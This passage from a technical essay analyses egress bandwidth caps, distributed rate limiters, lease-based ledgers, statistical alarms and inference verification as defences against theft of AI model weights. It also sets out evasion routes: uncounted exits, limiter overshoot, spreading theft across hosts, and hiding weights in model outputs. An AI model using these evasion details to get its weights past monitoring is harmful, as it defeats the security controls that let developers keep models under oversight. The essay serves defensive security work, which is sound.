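Greenblatt would reduce that trust by having several devices check the same cable. A splitter in the outgoing fibre sends part of the light to each of several independent monitors. Some monitors could come from an entirely different manufacturing process, in case the usual hardware contains a backdoor, and each could show its count on an attached screen instead of connecting to the internet. The monitors only receive copies of the traffic, so they can count it but can't slow it down, and a person or another device has to cut the link when a count gets too high.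 Byte counts also miss information carried in the timing of messages, but Greenblatt expects a defender can keep this negligible.

A defender can put two of these mechanisms in series. Suppose a gateway allows 50 GB a day and a 10 Mbit/s link follows it. With both working, stealing 2 TB takes 40 days. If someone switches off the gateway's limit, the theft still takes 18.5 days because of the link.

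### Finding every exit

All these designs assume that outbound data can leave by only one route, but an ordinary cluster has several. The table lists some common ones, with invented but realistic capacities for the 500-host cluster.

| Exit | Typical purpose | Capacity | Most it can add in a day | Time for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Logs, measurements and crash reports | 100 Mbit/s | 1.08 TB | 44 hours |
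| Management network | Restarting and repairing hosts remotely | 1 Gbit/s | 10.8 TB | 4.4 hours |
| Storage replication | Backups at another site | 10 Gbit/s | 108 TB | 27 minutes |
| Cloud interface | Storage and other services from a cloud provider | 25 Gbit/s | 270 TB | 11 minutes |
| Link between sites | Moving models and work | 100 Gbit/s | 1,080 TB | 2 min 40 s |

If the limiter doesn't count these exits, and their capacities are C₁, C₂ and so on, the most that can leave in a period T is:

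D + RT + (C₁ + C₂ + …) × T

Each uncounted exit adds its full capacity to the cluster's real limit, however little the developer normally sends through it. The telemetry connection might usually carry 5 GB a day, but a thief could send 1.08 TB a day through it. If the management network is the only exit the defender has overlooked, that limit is 10.9 TB a day instead of 100 GB, and the guaranteed delay falls from 20 days to under four and a half hours. If the only overlooked exit is a 10 Mbit/s line, the delay still falls to less than ten days.

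Host caps would still cover most of these exits. The management network is often an exception, since many servers have a separate controller with its own port for remote repairs.

Cloud storage is easy to overlook because data can leave it without crossing the cluster's boundary. RAND's examples of misconfiguration include 38 TB of confidential data that Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed and 6.5 TB that the airline Pegasus left in an unsecured storage bucket. The Microsoft data was 19 times the size of the invented model. When someone downloads from such a bucket, the data travels over the cloud provider's connection, so a limiter on the owner's own link doesn't count it.

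The boundary must also surround every copy of the weights. RAND warns that researchers may copy weights to separate servers for their own work, and that nobody may track those copies. It asks developers either to prevent this or to search their networks for copies regularly. If one of those servers has its own outbound connection, the weights can leave through it without counting against the main cluster's cap.

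A defender probably has to build a single boundary, since an existing cluster is unlikely to have one. Greenblatt imagines a windowless data centre with thick concrete walls and one entrance for people, electricity and data cables. Guards would search everyone who leaves, and staff inside would work in groups and watch one another. The developer could build and equip it under ordinary rules and close it off once training starts. The SL5 draft instead keeps the protected area small, with only the necessary software inside each enclave and one facility around it.

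A developer that rents machines has a harder task because it may have no cable of its own to slow down. Its boundary consists of the provider's routing rules, and a new public address or route can open another exit. The provider would have to force all traffic through one gateway and prevent the developer's administrators from changing this setup on their own.

Weights can also leave on physical media. A 2 TB drive fits in a pocket and holds as much data as the hypothetical cluster's budget lets out in 20 days. The SL5 draft relies on encryption and physical safeguards to protect drives used for large transfers, and Greenblatt's 25% estimate excludes thieves who get past the building's physical security.

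Defenders can look for missed exits by testing. SC-7(10) requires organisations to carry out exfiltration tests at intervals they choose, and RAND includes both automated and manual attempts to extract weights at SL4. Comparing traffic counters takes less work. If the hosts together recorded more external traffic than the boundary did, some of it left another way. This check works only while the hosts' counters are accurate.

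### What a single cap costs

A single limiter is a single point of failure. When it breaks, it either stops all traffic, which cuts off customers, or lets traffic through without a limit, which gives a thief a reason to break it. RAND puts security well ahead of availability at SL5, which favours stopping the traffic, but a commercial service may find that hard to accept.

A spare limiter helps with only one of these problems, depending on whether it is placed in series or in parallel. Two limiters in series maintain the cap if one lets everything through, but the service stops if either one blocks. Two in parallel keep the service running if one blocks, but if each allows 100 GB a day, the total doubles. If each allows 50 GB, the total stays at 100 GB, but customers have only half the usual budget whenever one limiter is blocking. Thiergart and colleagues face a similar problem with the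 encryption devices between sites, which should block traffic when they fail, and they leave the question of how to provide spares open.

A boundary limiter also can't always identify which host sent the data. The defender can place it before the gateway that replaces the hosts' addresses, but an intruder who controls a host can put a false address on its packets. The defender can catch most false addresses by checking each packet's address against the switch port it came from. Without reliable identification, the defender may know that someone has used the day's budget but still have to search 500 machines to find the source.

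The same problem affects customers. One faulty or hostile host can use up the budget and leave the other 499 waiting. A gateway can prevent this by serving the hosts in turn, so that each busy host gets an equal share of the rate, but only if it can tell them apart.

The cap doesn't protect everything a developer wants to keep secret. A later RAND report on algorithmic insights, such as better training methods, notes that they can leak through conversations or a visible screen. The SL5 draft includes such research among the assets to protect, but a volume limit does very little to protect it.

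The cap may be most restrictive for developers that train one model at several sites, because the machines regularly exchange updates to the weights during training. An update with one value for every parameter, stored at the same precision as the weights, would be 2 TB for the invented model and would take 20 days to send under a cap of 100 GB a day. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across sites may prove infeasible under their rules, and offer one speculative alternative, a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates once a day on physical media. A developer could instead exempt the link between its sites, but then the boundary would have to surround all of them, and an overlooked exit at any site would weaken the cap for the rest.

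## The case for limiters that share one budget

A single cap requires all traffic to leave through one exit, which some services can't arrange. They may run in several data centres, each with its own internet connection, or need separate lines for customers, backups and telemetry. A defender can instead put a limiter on every exit, or on every host, and have the limiters exchange counts so that total outgoing traffic stays within one budget.

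Raghavan and colleagues designed a system of limiters that share one budget for use by cloud providers. In their example, ten data centres have a combined limit of 100 Mbit/s. Giving each centre the full limit lets the total reach 1 Gbit/s, while dividing the limit among them leaves the shares of quiet centres unused. They wanted the ten limiters to behave as if all the traffic passed through one token bucket, so that capacity would move to whichever centre needed it. They designed the system to control costs. Customers tend to prefer a flat fee to a bill that rises with use, and a provider can offer a flat fee only if it can limit the total.

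### Three ways to share a rate

Raghavan and colleagues describe three designs. In each, a limiter measures how fast traffic arrives from its own hosts, over intervals as short as 50 milliseconds, and averages the results to smooth out brief jumps. It then sends its latest figures to a few other limiters chosen at random, a method called gossip. Gossip takes far fewer messages than having every limiter contact every other, and it keeps working when some limiters fail. The designs differ in what a limiter does with the information.

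In the **global token bucket**, every limiter has a bucket that refills at the full combined rate. The limiter removes tokens for its own packets and also at the rate that the other limiters last reported. If the combined limit is 10 Mbit/s and the others report 7 Mbit/s, 3 Mbit/s is left for local traffic. When a report is late, the bucket keeps draining at the old rate, so the design works badly with many limiters or on a network that loses messages.

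**Global random drop** uses no bucket. Each limiter adds up the demand at all the limiters, T, and compares it with the combined limit, L. If T is larger, the limiter drops each arriving packet with probability:

p = (T − L) ÷ T

If the hosts together try to send 15 Mbit/s and the limit is 10 Mbit/s, every limiter drops a third of its packets and 10 Mbit/s gets through. In general, when the total demand T exceeds the limit L, each limiter drops a fraction p of its packets, chosen so that T × (1 − p) = L. This controls only the average rate, because a limiter using random drop keeps applying an old value of p, however much traffic arrives, until it receives new figures. A token bucket, by contrast, never lets out more than its depth plus its refill.

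**Flow proportional share** gives each limiter a token bucket with its own local rate and keeps adjusting the local rates so that they add up to L. It relies on a property of TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. A TCP sender speeds up until packets go missing and then slows down, so one TCP connection, or flow, will fill whatever capacity is free. A limiter with one flow can therefore look as busy as a limiter with ten. To tell them apart, the limiters exchange weights (unrelated to a model's weights), which estimate how many flows at each limiter could use more capacity:

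1. A limiter that is using all of its local rate divides that rate by the speed of its fastest flow. The result is its weight, w. With a local rate of 6 Mbit/s and a fastest flow of 1 Mbit/s, w is 6. A flow that runs at half a megabit because of a bottleneck elsewhere counts as half a flow.
2. A limiter that is using less than its local rate sets w to d × W ÷ (L − d), where d is its current traffic and W is the sum of the other limiters' weights. This value makes its new local rate equal to d.
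3. The limiter sets its new local rate to L × w ÷ (W + w).
4. It passes w on to other limiters, which use it in their own next calculation.

Weights change mainly when flows start, stop or hit a new bottleneck, so a slightly old weight is usually still about right. Traffic rates fluctuate much more, so an old rate can be badly wrong.

### From two limiters to 490

The basic test used two limiters with a combined limit of 10 Mbit/s, close to the invented cluster's budget of 100 GB a day (9.3 Mbit/s). Three TCP flows went through one limiter and seven through the other, and the round trip between the limiters took 40 milliseconds. All three designs kept the total at about 10 Mbit/s. With the global token bucket, the limiter with seven flows used nearly all the capacity, while the other two designs divided it roughly 3 to 7. Flow proportional share also behaved like a single token bucket over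 tenths of a second, while the other designs let traffic out in bursts.

*Distributed Rate Limiter*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Torre, Chang and Wang, rebuilt the three designs and repeated this test. Their global token bucket also starved the limiter with three flows. When they followed the published description of random drop, traffic first shot up to nearly 20 Mbit/s and didn't settle near the limit. They had to add more smoothing, start dropping packets at 90% of the limit when traffic was rising, and drop 50% more packets than the formula requires. With those changes, random drop ran at about 10.4 Mbit/s. Flow proportional share settled at about 6.2 and 3.6 Mbit/s, which is within the limit and fairly close to a 7-to-3 split. The replication supports the original results for groups of two limiters, but the students didn't test larger groups.

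A steady excess of 4% hardly matters for weight theft, since it would shorten a 20-day transfer by about 18 hours. The early jump to 20 Mbit/s is more worrying because it happened before the limiters had reacted to each other's traffic, and a larger group of limiters can let much more through in that time.

Raghavan and colleagues tested larger groups, with up to 490 limiters, a combined limit of 50 Mbit/s and a network that could lose updates. Random drop failed to hold the limit with more than 50 limiters. Sending each update to more peers didn't help, because the method needs an accurate total sooner than gossip can supply it. Flow proportional share held the limit even with 490 limiters, nearly as many as the invented cluster has hosts. These limiters ran on seven physical machines and handled ordinary TCP traffic, so the test shows that the design works with many limiters, but not what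 happens when some hosts try to exceed the limit. Raghavan and colleagues left hostile conditions to future work.

They say communication used under 3% of the limit in this test, but they confused bits with bytes. Each limiter sent a 48-byte message to three others 20 times a second. That is 2,880 bytes a second, or 23 kbit/s, which matches the figure in their introduction. Together, the 490 limiters sent about 11 Mbit/s, or 23% of the limit.

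With 500 limiters, the same messages would add up to 124 GB a day, more than the egress budget. That is trivial on the internal network of one cluster, but if the limiters were at different sites and their messages crossed the boundary, the defender would have to update less often. Updating once a second would cut the total to about 6 GB a day.

The last trial compared flow proportional share with a static split on PlanetLab, a testbed for internet research. Ten web servers across North America shared a limit of 5 Mbit/s, and demand alternated every 30 seconds between all ten and four of them. Under a static split, four servers can use at most 2 Mbit/s. Flow proportional share delivered the full 5 Mbit/s, with occasional bursts above it, even though the network lost about one control message in 200. The invented cluster would benefit in the same way, because equal shares would let its ten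 busy hosts use only 2% of the budget.

### Keeping the total fixed

Stanojević and Shorten (2008), in *Fully Decentralized Emulation of Best-Effort and Processor Sharing Queues*, criticised random drop and flow proportional share as heuristics whose behaviour is hard to predict. Raghavan and colleagues had proved that flow proportional share stays at the right allocation once it gets there, but not that it always gets there. In Stanojević and Shorten's example, two limiters have five flows each. One flow has a much shorter round trip, so it runs ten times as fast as the other four at its limiter, and the limiters end up with weights of 5 and 1.4 instead of 5 and 5.

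An unfair division matters to customers, but a defender of model weights cares mostly about the total. The local rates add up to L only if all the limiters calculate them from the same set of weights. Suppose 500 limiters each have a weight of 1, and every weight then rises to 10 at once. Until the limiters learn of each other's new weights, each gives itself 10/509 of L, and together they allow almost ten times the limit. Smoothing slows such jumps but doesn't prevent them.

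One of the two algorithms that Stanojević and Shorten propose divides a total capacity of L among N limiters, each starting with L/N. Neighbouring limiters regularly compare what fraction of their packets they are dropping, and some capacity moves from the one dropping less to the one dropping more. These transfers leave the total at L.

The proof assumes that both limiters change their rates at the same time. On a real network, one limiter might raise its rate when the message telling the other to lower its rate has been lost. The safe order is for the limiter giving up bandwidth to lower its rate before the other raises its own.

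### When limiters lose contact

A limiter that receives no updates from the others may continue to count their traffic as very low. If a fault, congestion or an attack cuts off all N limiters from one another, each could allow the full combined limit, and the total could reach N times that limit. In the invented cluster, each of the 500 hosts could then send 100 GB a day. The guaranteed delay would fall from 20 days to 58 minutes, the time a host would need to send its 4 GB part of the model.

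As a remedy, Raghavan and colleagues propose that every limiter know N from the start and track how many peers it can reach. For each peer it loses, it subtracts L/N from the combined limit it uses in its calculations and stops counting that peer's traffic. If the cluster splits into groups of 300 and 200 hosts, the larger group can send up to 60 GB a day and the smaller up to 40 GB. A host cut off from all its peers can send up to 200 MB, as under the static split. The total limit stays at 100 GB a day however the cluster breaks up, but busy hosts may have to make customers wait until the connection returns.

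The remedy works only once the limiters detect the break, and until then they use old figures. N also has to be up to date, because adding hosts without updating it raises the total, as it does under the static split.

Under a daily quota, limiters that lose contact with each other must divide only what remains of the budget. If contact breaks after the cluster has sent 80 GB of a 100 GB budget, each of the 500 hosts may send only another 40 MB that day.

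### Reporting after sending

Even when every message arrives, limiters that report traffic after the event can let out more than the budget. Let B be the budget, c the fastest rate at which each of N hosts can send, and τ the longest time between a byte leaving and every limiter acting on it. Suppose the total reaches B at some moment. All the limiters will have stopped sending within a further time τ, and until then each host can send at most c × τ. So:

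bytes sent ≤ B + N × c × τ

The second term is the overshoot. With 10 Gbit/s links, each host can send 1.25 GB a second, so 500 hosts can send 625 GB, almost a third of the model, during a one-second delay. Torre and colleagues estimate that a gossip update would take about one second to spread through 1,000 limiters, so a delay of that length is realistic.

The lines out of the cluster may not be able to carry that much. The five exits listed in the previous section have a combined capacity of about 136 Gbit/s, or 17 GB per second.

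The overshoot doesn't depend on the budget B, so a smaller budget wouldn't reduce it. The defender has to shorten the delay or slow the hosts. A cap of 10 Mbit/s on each host, with negligible bucket depth, reduces the overshoot from 625 GB to 0.6 GB. This cap wouldn't interfere with normal work, because the ten busy hosts need only about 0.9 Mbit/s each on average, and any single host could still use the whole daily budget.

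| Delay | Overshoot with 10 Gbit/s links | Overshoot with a 10 Mbit/s cap on every host |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 625 GB | 0.6 GB |
| 3 seconds | 1,875 GB | 1.9 GB |
| 30 seconds | 18,750 GB | 19 GB |
| 5 minutes | 187,500 GB | 188 GB |

The host caps need shallow buckets as well. A depth of 100 MB would add 50 GB to every figure in the last column.

If the count resets each midnight, the overshoot can happen again the next day. At 725 GB a day (the budget plus 625 GB), an attacker could take the whole model within three daily budget periods. The ledger could carry the excess over to later days, but after an overshoot of 625 GB the service would have to send nothing for about six days. The designs that Raghavan and colleagues tested control a rate and keep no record of past excesses once demand falls, so a defender who wants to limit volume also needs a running total.

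### Leases taken before sending

With a lease, a limiter gets permission before it sends anything. A central ledger keeps track of the remaining budget, and the limiters draw on it as follows:

1. A limiter asks the ledger for a lease, for example of 20 MB.
2. The ledger subtracts 20 MB from the remaining budget and then grants the lease. If too little remains, it refuses.
3. The limiter subtracts every outgoing packet from its lease.
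4. When the lease runs low, the limiter asks for another one. If it doesn't get one in time, it stops sending.

Let U be the part of the budget that the ledger hasn't lent out, H the part that limiters hold but haven't used, and S the volume they have sent. A grant moves bytes from U to H, and sending moves them from H to S, so at every moment:

U + H + S = B

None of these amounts can be negative, so S can't exceed B. This bound doesn't depend on delay or link speed. A slow network makes limiters wait for their leases, but it never lets them exceed the budget. The bound does require the ledger and all the limiters to count correctly.

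The drawback is that hosts can hold budget they don't need. If each of the 500 hosts holds an unused lease of 20 MB, 10 GB of the day's 100 GB is unavailable to other hosts. Leases of 2 MB would reduce that to 1 GB, but the limiters would have to request them more often. To spend the full daily budget, the cluster needs 5,000 leases of 20 MB, or one about every 17 seconds. With 2 MB leases, it needs one about every 1.7 seconds. That is still a very light load compared with the 30,000 gossip messages a second that 500 limiters would exchange at the rate in the earlier test.

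Very small leases can cause delays for customers. At 10 Gbit/s, a host uses up a 20 MB lease in 16 milliseconds, so it has to request the next one well before the current one runs out. With a host cap of 10 Mbit/s, the same lease lasts at least 16 seconds. The ledger can also reduce waste by lending to hosts only when they have something to send.

A few mistakes in the implementation could still break the bound:

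- If the network delivers the same grant twice, the limiter might count it twice. Each lease needs a unique number so that the limiter can ignore duplicates.
- If a limiter crashes, the ledger can't tell how much of the lease it had used, so it has to treat the whole lease as spent. A restart then costs up to 20 MB of the budget, whereas restarting an ordinary token bucket can add a full bucket to the total.
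- If leases remain valid past midnight, hosts can spend up to 10 GB from the old day on top of the new day's budget. Each lease should therefore name the day it belongs to.

YouTube's *Doorman*, an open-source program for sharing capacity among many clients, leases out rates, usually in requests per second, instead of volumes. A typical lease lasts five minutes, and the client is supposed to check in every five seconds. If the server stays unreachable until the lease expires, the client falls back to a setting that the operator has chosen, which can be zero, a fixed rate or no limit. Falling back to no limit would defeat an egress budget. A fixed rate is safe if the operator has set aside enough of the budget for it. In the invented cluster, the ledger could lend out 80 GB a day and keep 20 GB in reserve, which gives each host 40 MB to use during an outage.

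When one Doorman server takes over from another, it has no record of existing leases. By default it spends one full lease length collecting clients' reports of the capacity they hold, and lets them keep that capacity in the meantime. After that, any unreported lease must have expired. This works for a rate because the capacity becomes free again when the lease ends. An egress ledger needs a permanent record of what it has lent, because bytes that have left the cluster don't come back. It also needs a reliable way to choose a single master, because two servers acting as master could lend out the same budget twice.

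YouTube warns that Doorman relies on clients to cooperate and doesn't protect against those that misbehave. Amazon's database service DynamoDB also combines local limits with central accounting. According to uvdn7's *Notes on Amazon's DynamoDB USENIX ATC'22 Paper*, DynamoDB's request routers keep their own token buckets and refill them only occasionally from a central service, so they don't have to contact it for every request.

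### Shared limits in production

Google has shared bandwidth among far more machines than there are in the invented cluster. *BwE* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2015) describes the company's Bandwidth Enforcer, which covered hundreds of thousands of end points and had by then allocated capacity on the private network between Google's data centres for several years. A program on each host reports that host's traffic every five seconds. Higher levels combine these reports and pass them on every 10 to 15 seconds to a global enforcer, which divides the capacity and sends allocations back down. The hosts then apply the allocations with Linux token buckets.

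The system is designed to make good use of expensive links while respecting priorities and treating services of equal priority fairly. Google runs many of these links at 90% of capacity. The system is meant to control large flows within a few minutes, which is fast enough for big file copies between data centres but would be far too slow for an egress budget. With 10 Gbit/s links, all 500 hosts could send their 4 GB parts of the model in 3.2 seconds, before the next host report was due. With host caps of 10 Mbit/s, they could still send a total of 188 GB in five minutes.

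Bandwidth Enforcer sometimes allocates more than a link can carry. In one round of allocation, for instance, it may offer low-priority copying traffic 105% of a link's capacity to fill any gaps. This does little harm because the link drops the excess. An egress budget is usually much smaller than the links' capacity, so the links would carry any excess allocation and let more data out.

Google also saves effort by enforcing limits on only about 10% of flows, which carry 94% of the traffic. A theft spread over 20 days and 500 hosts needs only 18.5 kbit/s from each host, and the system would probably not limit flows that small.

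When hosts lose contact with the enforcers, they keep their last allocations for several minutes. If the loss of contact lasts longer, Google removes the limits in most cases and relies on ordinary congestion control, though some copying traffic gets a low fixed rate. Kumar and colleagues value this because the network keeps working when its control system fails. A defender of model weights would want the low fixed rate for all traffic.

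Uber made a similar choice for its Global Rate Limiter, which protects its services from overload. *Uber's Rate Limiting System* (Jiang, Gutal and Sheth, 2026) reports that the limiter handles about 80 million requests a second across more than 1,100 services. Uber first gave each proxy (a program that relays requests) its own token bucket, but some proxies with uneven traffic rejected requests while the total was still below the limit. The company now uses the same drop formula as global random drop. The proxies report to an aggregator in their zone instead of gossiping, and controllers combine the zones' totals and update the drop rates every second. The formula therefore seems usable with far more than 50 limiters if a hierarchy collects the counts.

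Uber's system counts requests, not bytes, and it lets all traffic through if the control system fails. Its limits also lag behind the traffic by up to two or three seconds. Jiang and colleagues say this rarely affects accuracy except when a caller sends a very short, extremely large burst. That exception is minor for a company protecting its services, but 500 hosts with 10 Gbit/s links could send nearly the whole model in a three-second burst.

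Meta reallocates capacity more slowly. *Network Entitlement* describes how its network team promises each service an amount of bandwidth for an agreed period. A defender could likewise set the shares of an egress budget for a fixed period, perhaps a day, and avoid constant messages between limiters. But Meta's promises are meant to guarantee each service enough bandwidth, while a defender would have to enforce each share as a maximum.

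An egress ledger could directly copy one feature of Bandwidth Enforcer, which compares the traffic on each link with what the hosts have reported and subtracts any unexplained traffic from the capacity it hands out. With a counter at every exit, the ledger could charge unexplained bytes to the shared budget. If a limiter stopped counting, its traffic would then reduce what the other hosts could send, but only after the ledger received the exit's count.

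## The case for using caps to support detection

A patient thief can get the model out even if the limiters never exceed their shared budget. If that budget is 100 GB a day, a thief who gets all of it needs 20 days to take the 2 TB model, and the defender can't cut the budget far without making customers wait. Some defenders therefore value a cap mainly because it slows a theft, which gives them more time to notice it and makes the thief send data for long enough to leave a trace.

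### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic has described its own egress limits as an aid to detection since it introduced them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the bandwidth controls "preliminary" and more experimental than the other measures, many of which follow established practice. The company expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had compromised a large part of its systems would find it very hard to get the weights out undetected. Unusual bandwidth use would reveal a possible theft, and security systems could then block the traffic.

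Anthropic also reported that setting up the controls improved its detection and response, because it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and how. This early benefit didn't depend on a low limit. Anthropic saw the controls as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, in case that becomes necessary. In its public announcement, it promised to keep improving the controls.

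Anthropic no longer calls the limits preliminary in the list of controls in its February 2026 risk report, but it gives no rate or test result there. It published a second risk report on 14 August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the second report again lists egress limits among ten security controls, and Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the egress limits have a caveat.

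Neither the security section of the 2025 report nor the February 2026 appendix on weight security specifies whether Anthropic limits traffic per host or in total, and the summary by ai.rud.is doesn't make this clear for August. The first two describe limits on data leaving secure or sensitive "environments", which suggests a total measured at a boundary, but per-host caps would also fit. In the invented cluster, the choice could change how long a theft takes by a factor of 500.

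### What a delay is worth

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) uses a simple model in which the defender has a fixed chance of detecting an intruder each day. If that chance is p, the chance of catching a theft that lasts n days is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, the defender catches a one-day theft 5% of the time, a 20-day theft 64% of the time and a 200-day theft almost always. Compression helps the thief because it shortens the transfer. If someone shrank the 2 TB of weights to 500 GB, sending them at 100 GB a day would take five days, and the chance of catching the theft would fall to 23%.

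A fixed daily chance is a reasonable assumption for discoveries unrelated to traffic, such as an outside tip or a routine software update that removes the intruder's access. It's less reasonable for an alarm based on traffic, because a thief who sends less each day is harder to detect that day. With such an alarm, how much a slow transfer helps the defender depends on how well the alarm combines weak evidence across time and hosts.

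### Many slow streams and one total

Suppose all 500 hosts in the invented cluster send answers to customers. Each host sends an average of 120 MB a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far a typical day falls from the average) of 60 MB, so the cluster averages 60 GB a day. A thief who sends an extra 12 MB a day from every host, or 6 GB in all, needs about 11 months to copy out the model. Total traffic then averages 66 GB a day, well within a budget of 100 GB.

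On one host, the extra 12 MB is only a fifth of a standard deviation. Suppose the defender sets an alarm for any host that sends 300 MB or more in a day, three standard deviations above average. If traffic follows a bell curve, about 0.7 hosts a day will set off the alarm by chance. The theft raises this to about 1.3, and staff who looked at any one of those hosts would see an ordinary busy day. Extreme days are usually more common in real traffic than under a bell curve, so false alarms would probably be more frequent.

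Theft becomes easier to detect over time. The stolen volume grows in proportion to the number of days, while random variation in total traffic grows only with the square root of that number, because high and low days partly cancel out. Over 25 independent days, the theft adds 300 MB on each host and the standard deviation is 60 × √25 = 300 MB, so the excess is one standard deviation, which is still unremarkable.

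Adding up hosts works in the same way. If N independent hosts each send an extra volume d every day for T days, and s is the daily standard deviation on one host, the excess on the total, measured in standard deviations, is:

d × √(N × T) ÷ s

With 500 hosts over 25 days, that comes to about 22, which would practically never happen by chance. The table compares three ways to steal the same 6 GB a day.

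| Hosts that the thief uses | Extra data per host per day | Excess on each of those hosts after 25 days | Excess on the total after 25 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 MB | 500 standard deviations | 22 standard deviations |
| 50 | 120 MB | 10 standard deviations | 22 standard deviations |
| 500 | 12 MB | 1 standard deviation | 22 standard deviations |

Per-host alarms easily catch a theft that uses one host or 50, and tight per-host caps would block much of it. A thief who controls the whole cluster therefore has good reason to spread the theft across all 500 hosts, and then it is detectable only in the cluster's total egress.

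The figure of 22 assumes that each host's traffic varies independently, which is unlikely. A product launch or a public holiday affects all of them at once. If the traffic of any two hosts has a correlation of r, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) increases by a factor of:

1 + (N − 1) × r

Even a correlation of 0.05 makes this factor about 26 for 500 hosts. The standard deviation of the daily total rises from 1.3 GB to 6.8 GB, and the excess after 25 days falls from 22 standard deviations to about 4.4. Adding hosts then hardly improves detection, because with the same extra volume on each host, the excess stays below 4.5 standard deviations for a cluster of any size.

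An excess of 4.4 standard deviations is still strong evidence that something has changed, but the cause may be innocent. A 10% rise in customer use would also add 6 GB a day. The defender can distinguish theft from higher use by comparing the bytes that left with the size of the answers the service recorded. This removes most of the variation that hosts share, since busy days produce both more answers and more bytes. A thief could evade this comparison by hiding data inside the answers, which would require a different check.

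### Adding up small excesses over time

A test over a fixed 25 days is slow to catch a theft that begins near the end of the period. A cumulative-sum test, often called CUSUM, updates a running score every day instead. For the invented cluster, it could work like this:

1. Each day, the monitor takes the total outbound traffic and subtracts 63 GB, which is the normal 60 GB plus half of the 6 GB theft it is meant to catch.
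2. It adds the result, which may be negative, to the score. If the score falls below zero, the monitor sets it back to zero.
3. When the score passes 34 GB, the monitor raises an alarm.

The score tends to fall by 3 GB a day without a theft, which keeps it near zero, and to rise by 3 GB a day with the theft. If the hosts have a correlation of 0.05, a standard approximation puts the average time to detect the theft at about 11 days, with a false alarm about every 18 months. In those 11 days the thief takes just under 70 GB, or 3.5% of the model. If the hosts were independent, the defender could lower the threshold to about 1 GB and would usually catch the theft on the first day.

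The defender could also run a separate test on each host, with thresholds high enough to keep the cluster's overall false-alarm rate the same. Even with independent hosts, the first alarm would then come after roughly three months, when more than a quarter of the model would have left the cluster.

Slowing down helps the thief less than one might expect. At 3 GB a day, the test on the total takes about 38 days on average to raise an alarm, by which time the thief has about 110 GB. This assumes the defender knows what normal traffic is. If the monitor recalculates its baseline from recent weeks, a long theft gradually becomes part of it. A baseline calculated from recorded answers is better, because it accounts for growth in the service without counting the thief's traffic as normal.

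### An alarm on the total without every count

One report per host per day is enough for that test, but a defender may also want to know within seconds when the day's total reaches, say, 80 GB. The total would reach that level by chance only about once in 19 months. If every host reported every second, the monitor would receive 43 million reports a day. A single cluster could handle that, but reporting so often would be wasteful across several sites.

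Computer scientists have worked on this problem for some time. Jain and colleagues proposed alarms on network-wide conditions in 2004, under the name distributed triggers, and Cormode and colleagues studied in 2008 how few messages such monitoring needs, under the name functional monitoring. One simple scheme for the 80 GB alarm has three steps:

1. The monitor divides 80 GB by twice the number of hosts, which gives 80 MB. Each host sends a short signal whenever another 80 MB has left it.
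2. After 500 signals, the monitor knows that at least 40 GB has left. Each host also has less than 80 MB that it hasn't reported yet, or less than 40 GB over all hosts, so the total is still below 80 GB.
3. The monitor asks every host for its exact count, works out how much remains before 80 GB, and starts again with that smaller amount.

Each round at least halves the remaining amount. After seven rounds, less than 1% of the 80 GB is left, and the monitor can raise the alarm. This takes about 2,000 messages a round, or 14,000 in all. The alarm comes slightly early, and it can come late only if messages are late. A host that has lost contact looks the same as a quiet one, so every host should also regularly confirm that it still works.

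### Data hidden in answers

Counting bytes can't reveal a thief who hides weights in the answers customers receive, because those bytes are supposed to leave. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check the answers themselves.

The method relies on how a model generates text. At each position, the model gives every possible token a probability, and the software chooses one using random numbers derived from a starting value called a seed. Running the same model again with the same prompt and seed should produce nearly the same tokens. A compromised server that hides data in its output has to choose other tokens at least some of the time.

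In the proposed system, a gateway records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server checks a random sample with a trusted copy of the model. The server can process a finished answer in a single pass, which uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than generating the answer. The security team investigates large discrepancies.

Processors don't always add numbers in the same order, so rounding differs slightly between runs and occasionally changes which token the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues therefore sort tokens into three classes. A token is safe if rounding could plausibly explain it, suspicious if rounding is a less plausible explanation but the token is still among the model's top choices, and dangerous otherwise. When the cut-off is the top eight choices, a suspicious token can carry at most three bits of hidden data.

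The paper then calculates the most a thief could hide using only tokens that the verifier would accept. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, this came to less than 0.5% of what the thief could otherwise send. In the paper's example, stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends about 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. The paper is inconsistent about the rate of false positives, which is below 1% in the abstract but 0.01% in the list of contributions.

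The limit is a worst case, so a real thief would probably get less. But all four models tested had only 3 to 30 billion parameters, and the result may not carry over to models with trillions. The calculation also assumes that the logs and the verification server are trustworthy, that nobody can predict which answers the server will check, and that data can't leave in other ways, such as through the timing of messages.

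Verification and a cap work well together. If the hypothetical cluster sends 60 GB of answers a day and verification limits a thief to using 0.5% of that, only 300 MB of weights leaves each day, and stealing the 2 TB model takes 18 years. The cap stops the thief from getting around this by sending much more data than customers asked for.

Checking a sample is enough because stealing weights takes many messages. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. The hypothetical cluster sends about 10 million thousand-word answers a day, so the larger sample is just over 0.1% of them. Sampling is much less useful against a single harmful act. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings in August all involved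 a type of traffic that the company checked only 0.2% of.

A tiny leak per token can add up to a lot of data. At 0.03 bits per token, a thousand-word answer carries less than six bytes of the model. But a service that sends 1 TB of text a day produces about 250 billion tokens, which could carry nearly 1 GB a day, enough to leak the whole invented model in about six years. No single answer would reveal the leak, so the defender has to combine evidence from the whole fleet.

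Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to do this. The defender doesn't know whether a thief will use all of one customer's answers, the first token of many customers' answers or everything from one processor. The defender could keep separate running scores for customers, hosts and the whole fleet, and set each threshold a little higher so the extra tests don't cause more false alarms.

### How well a running score works

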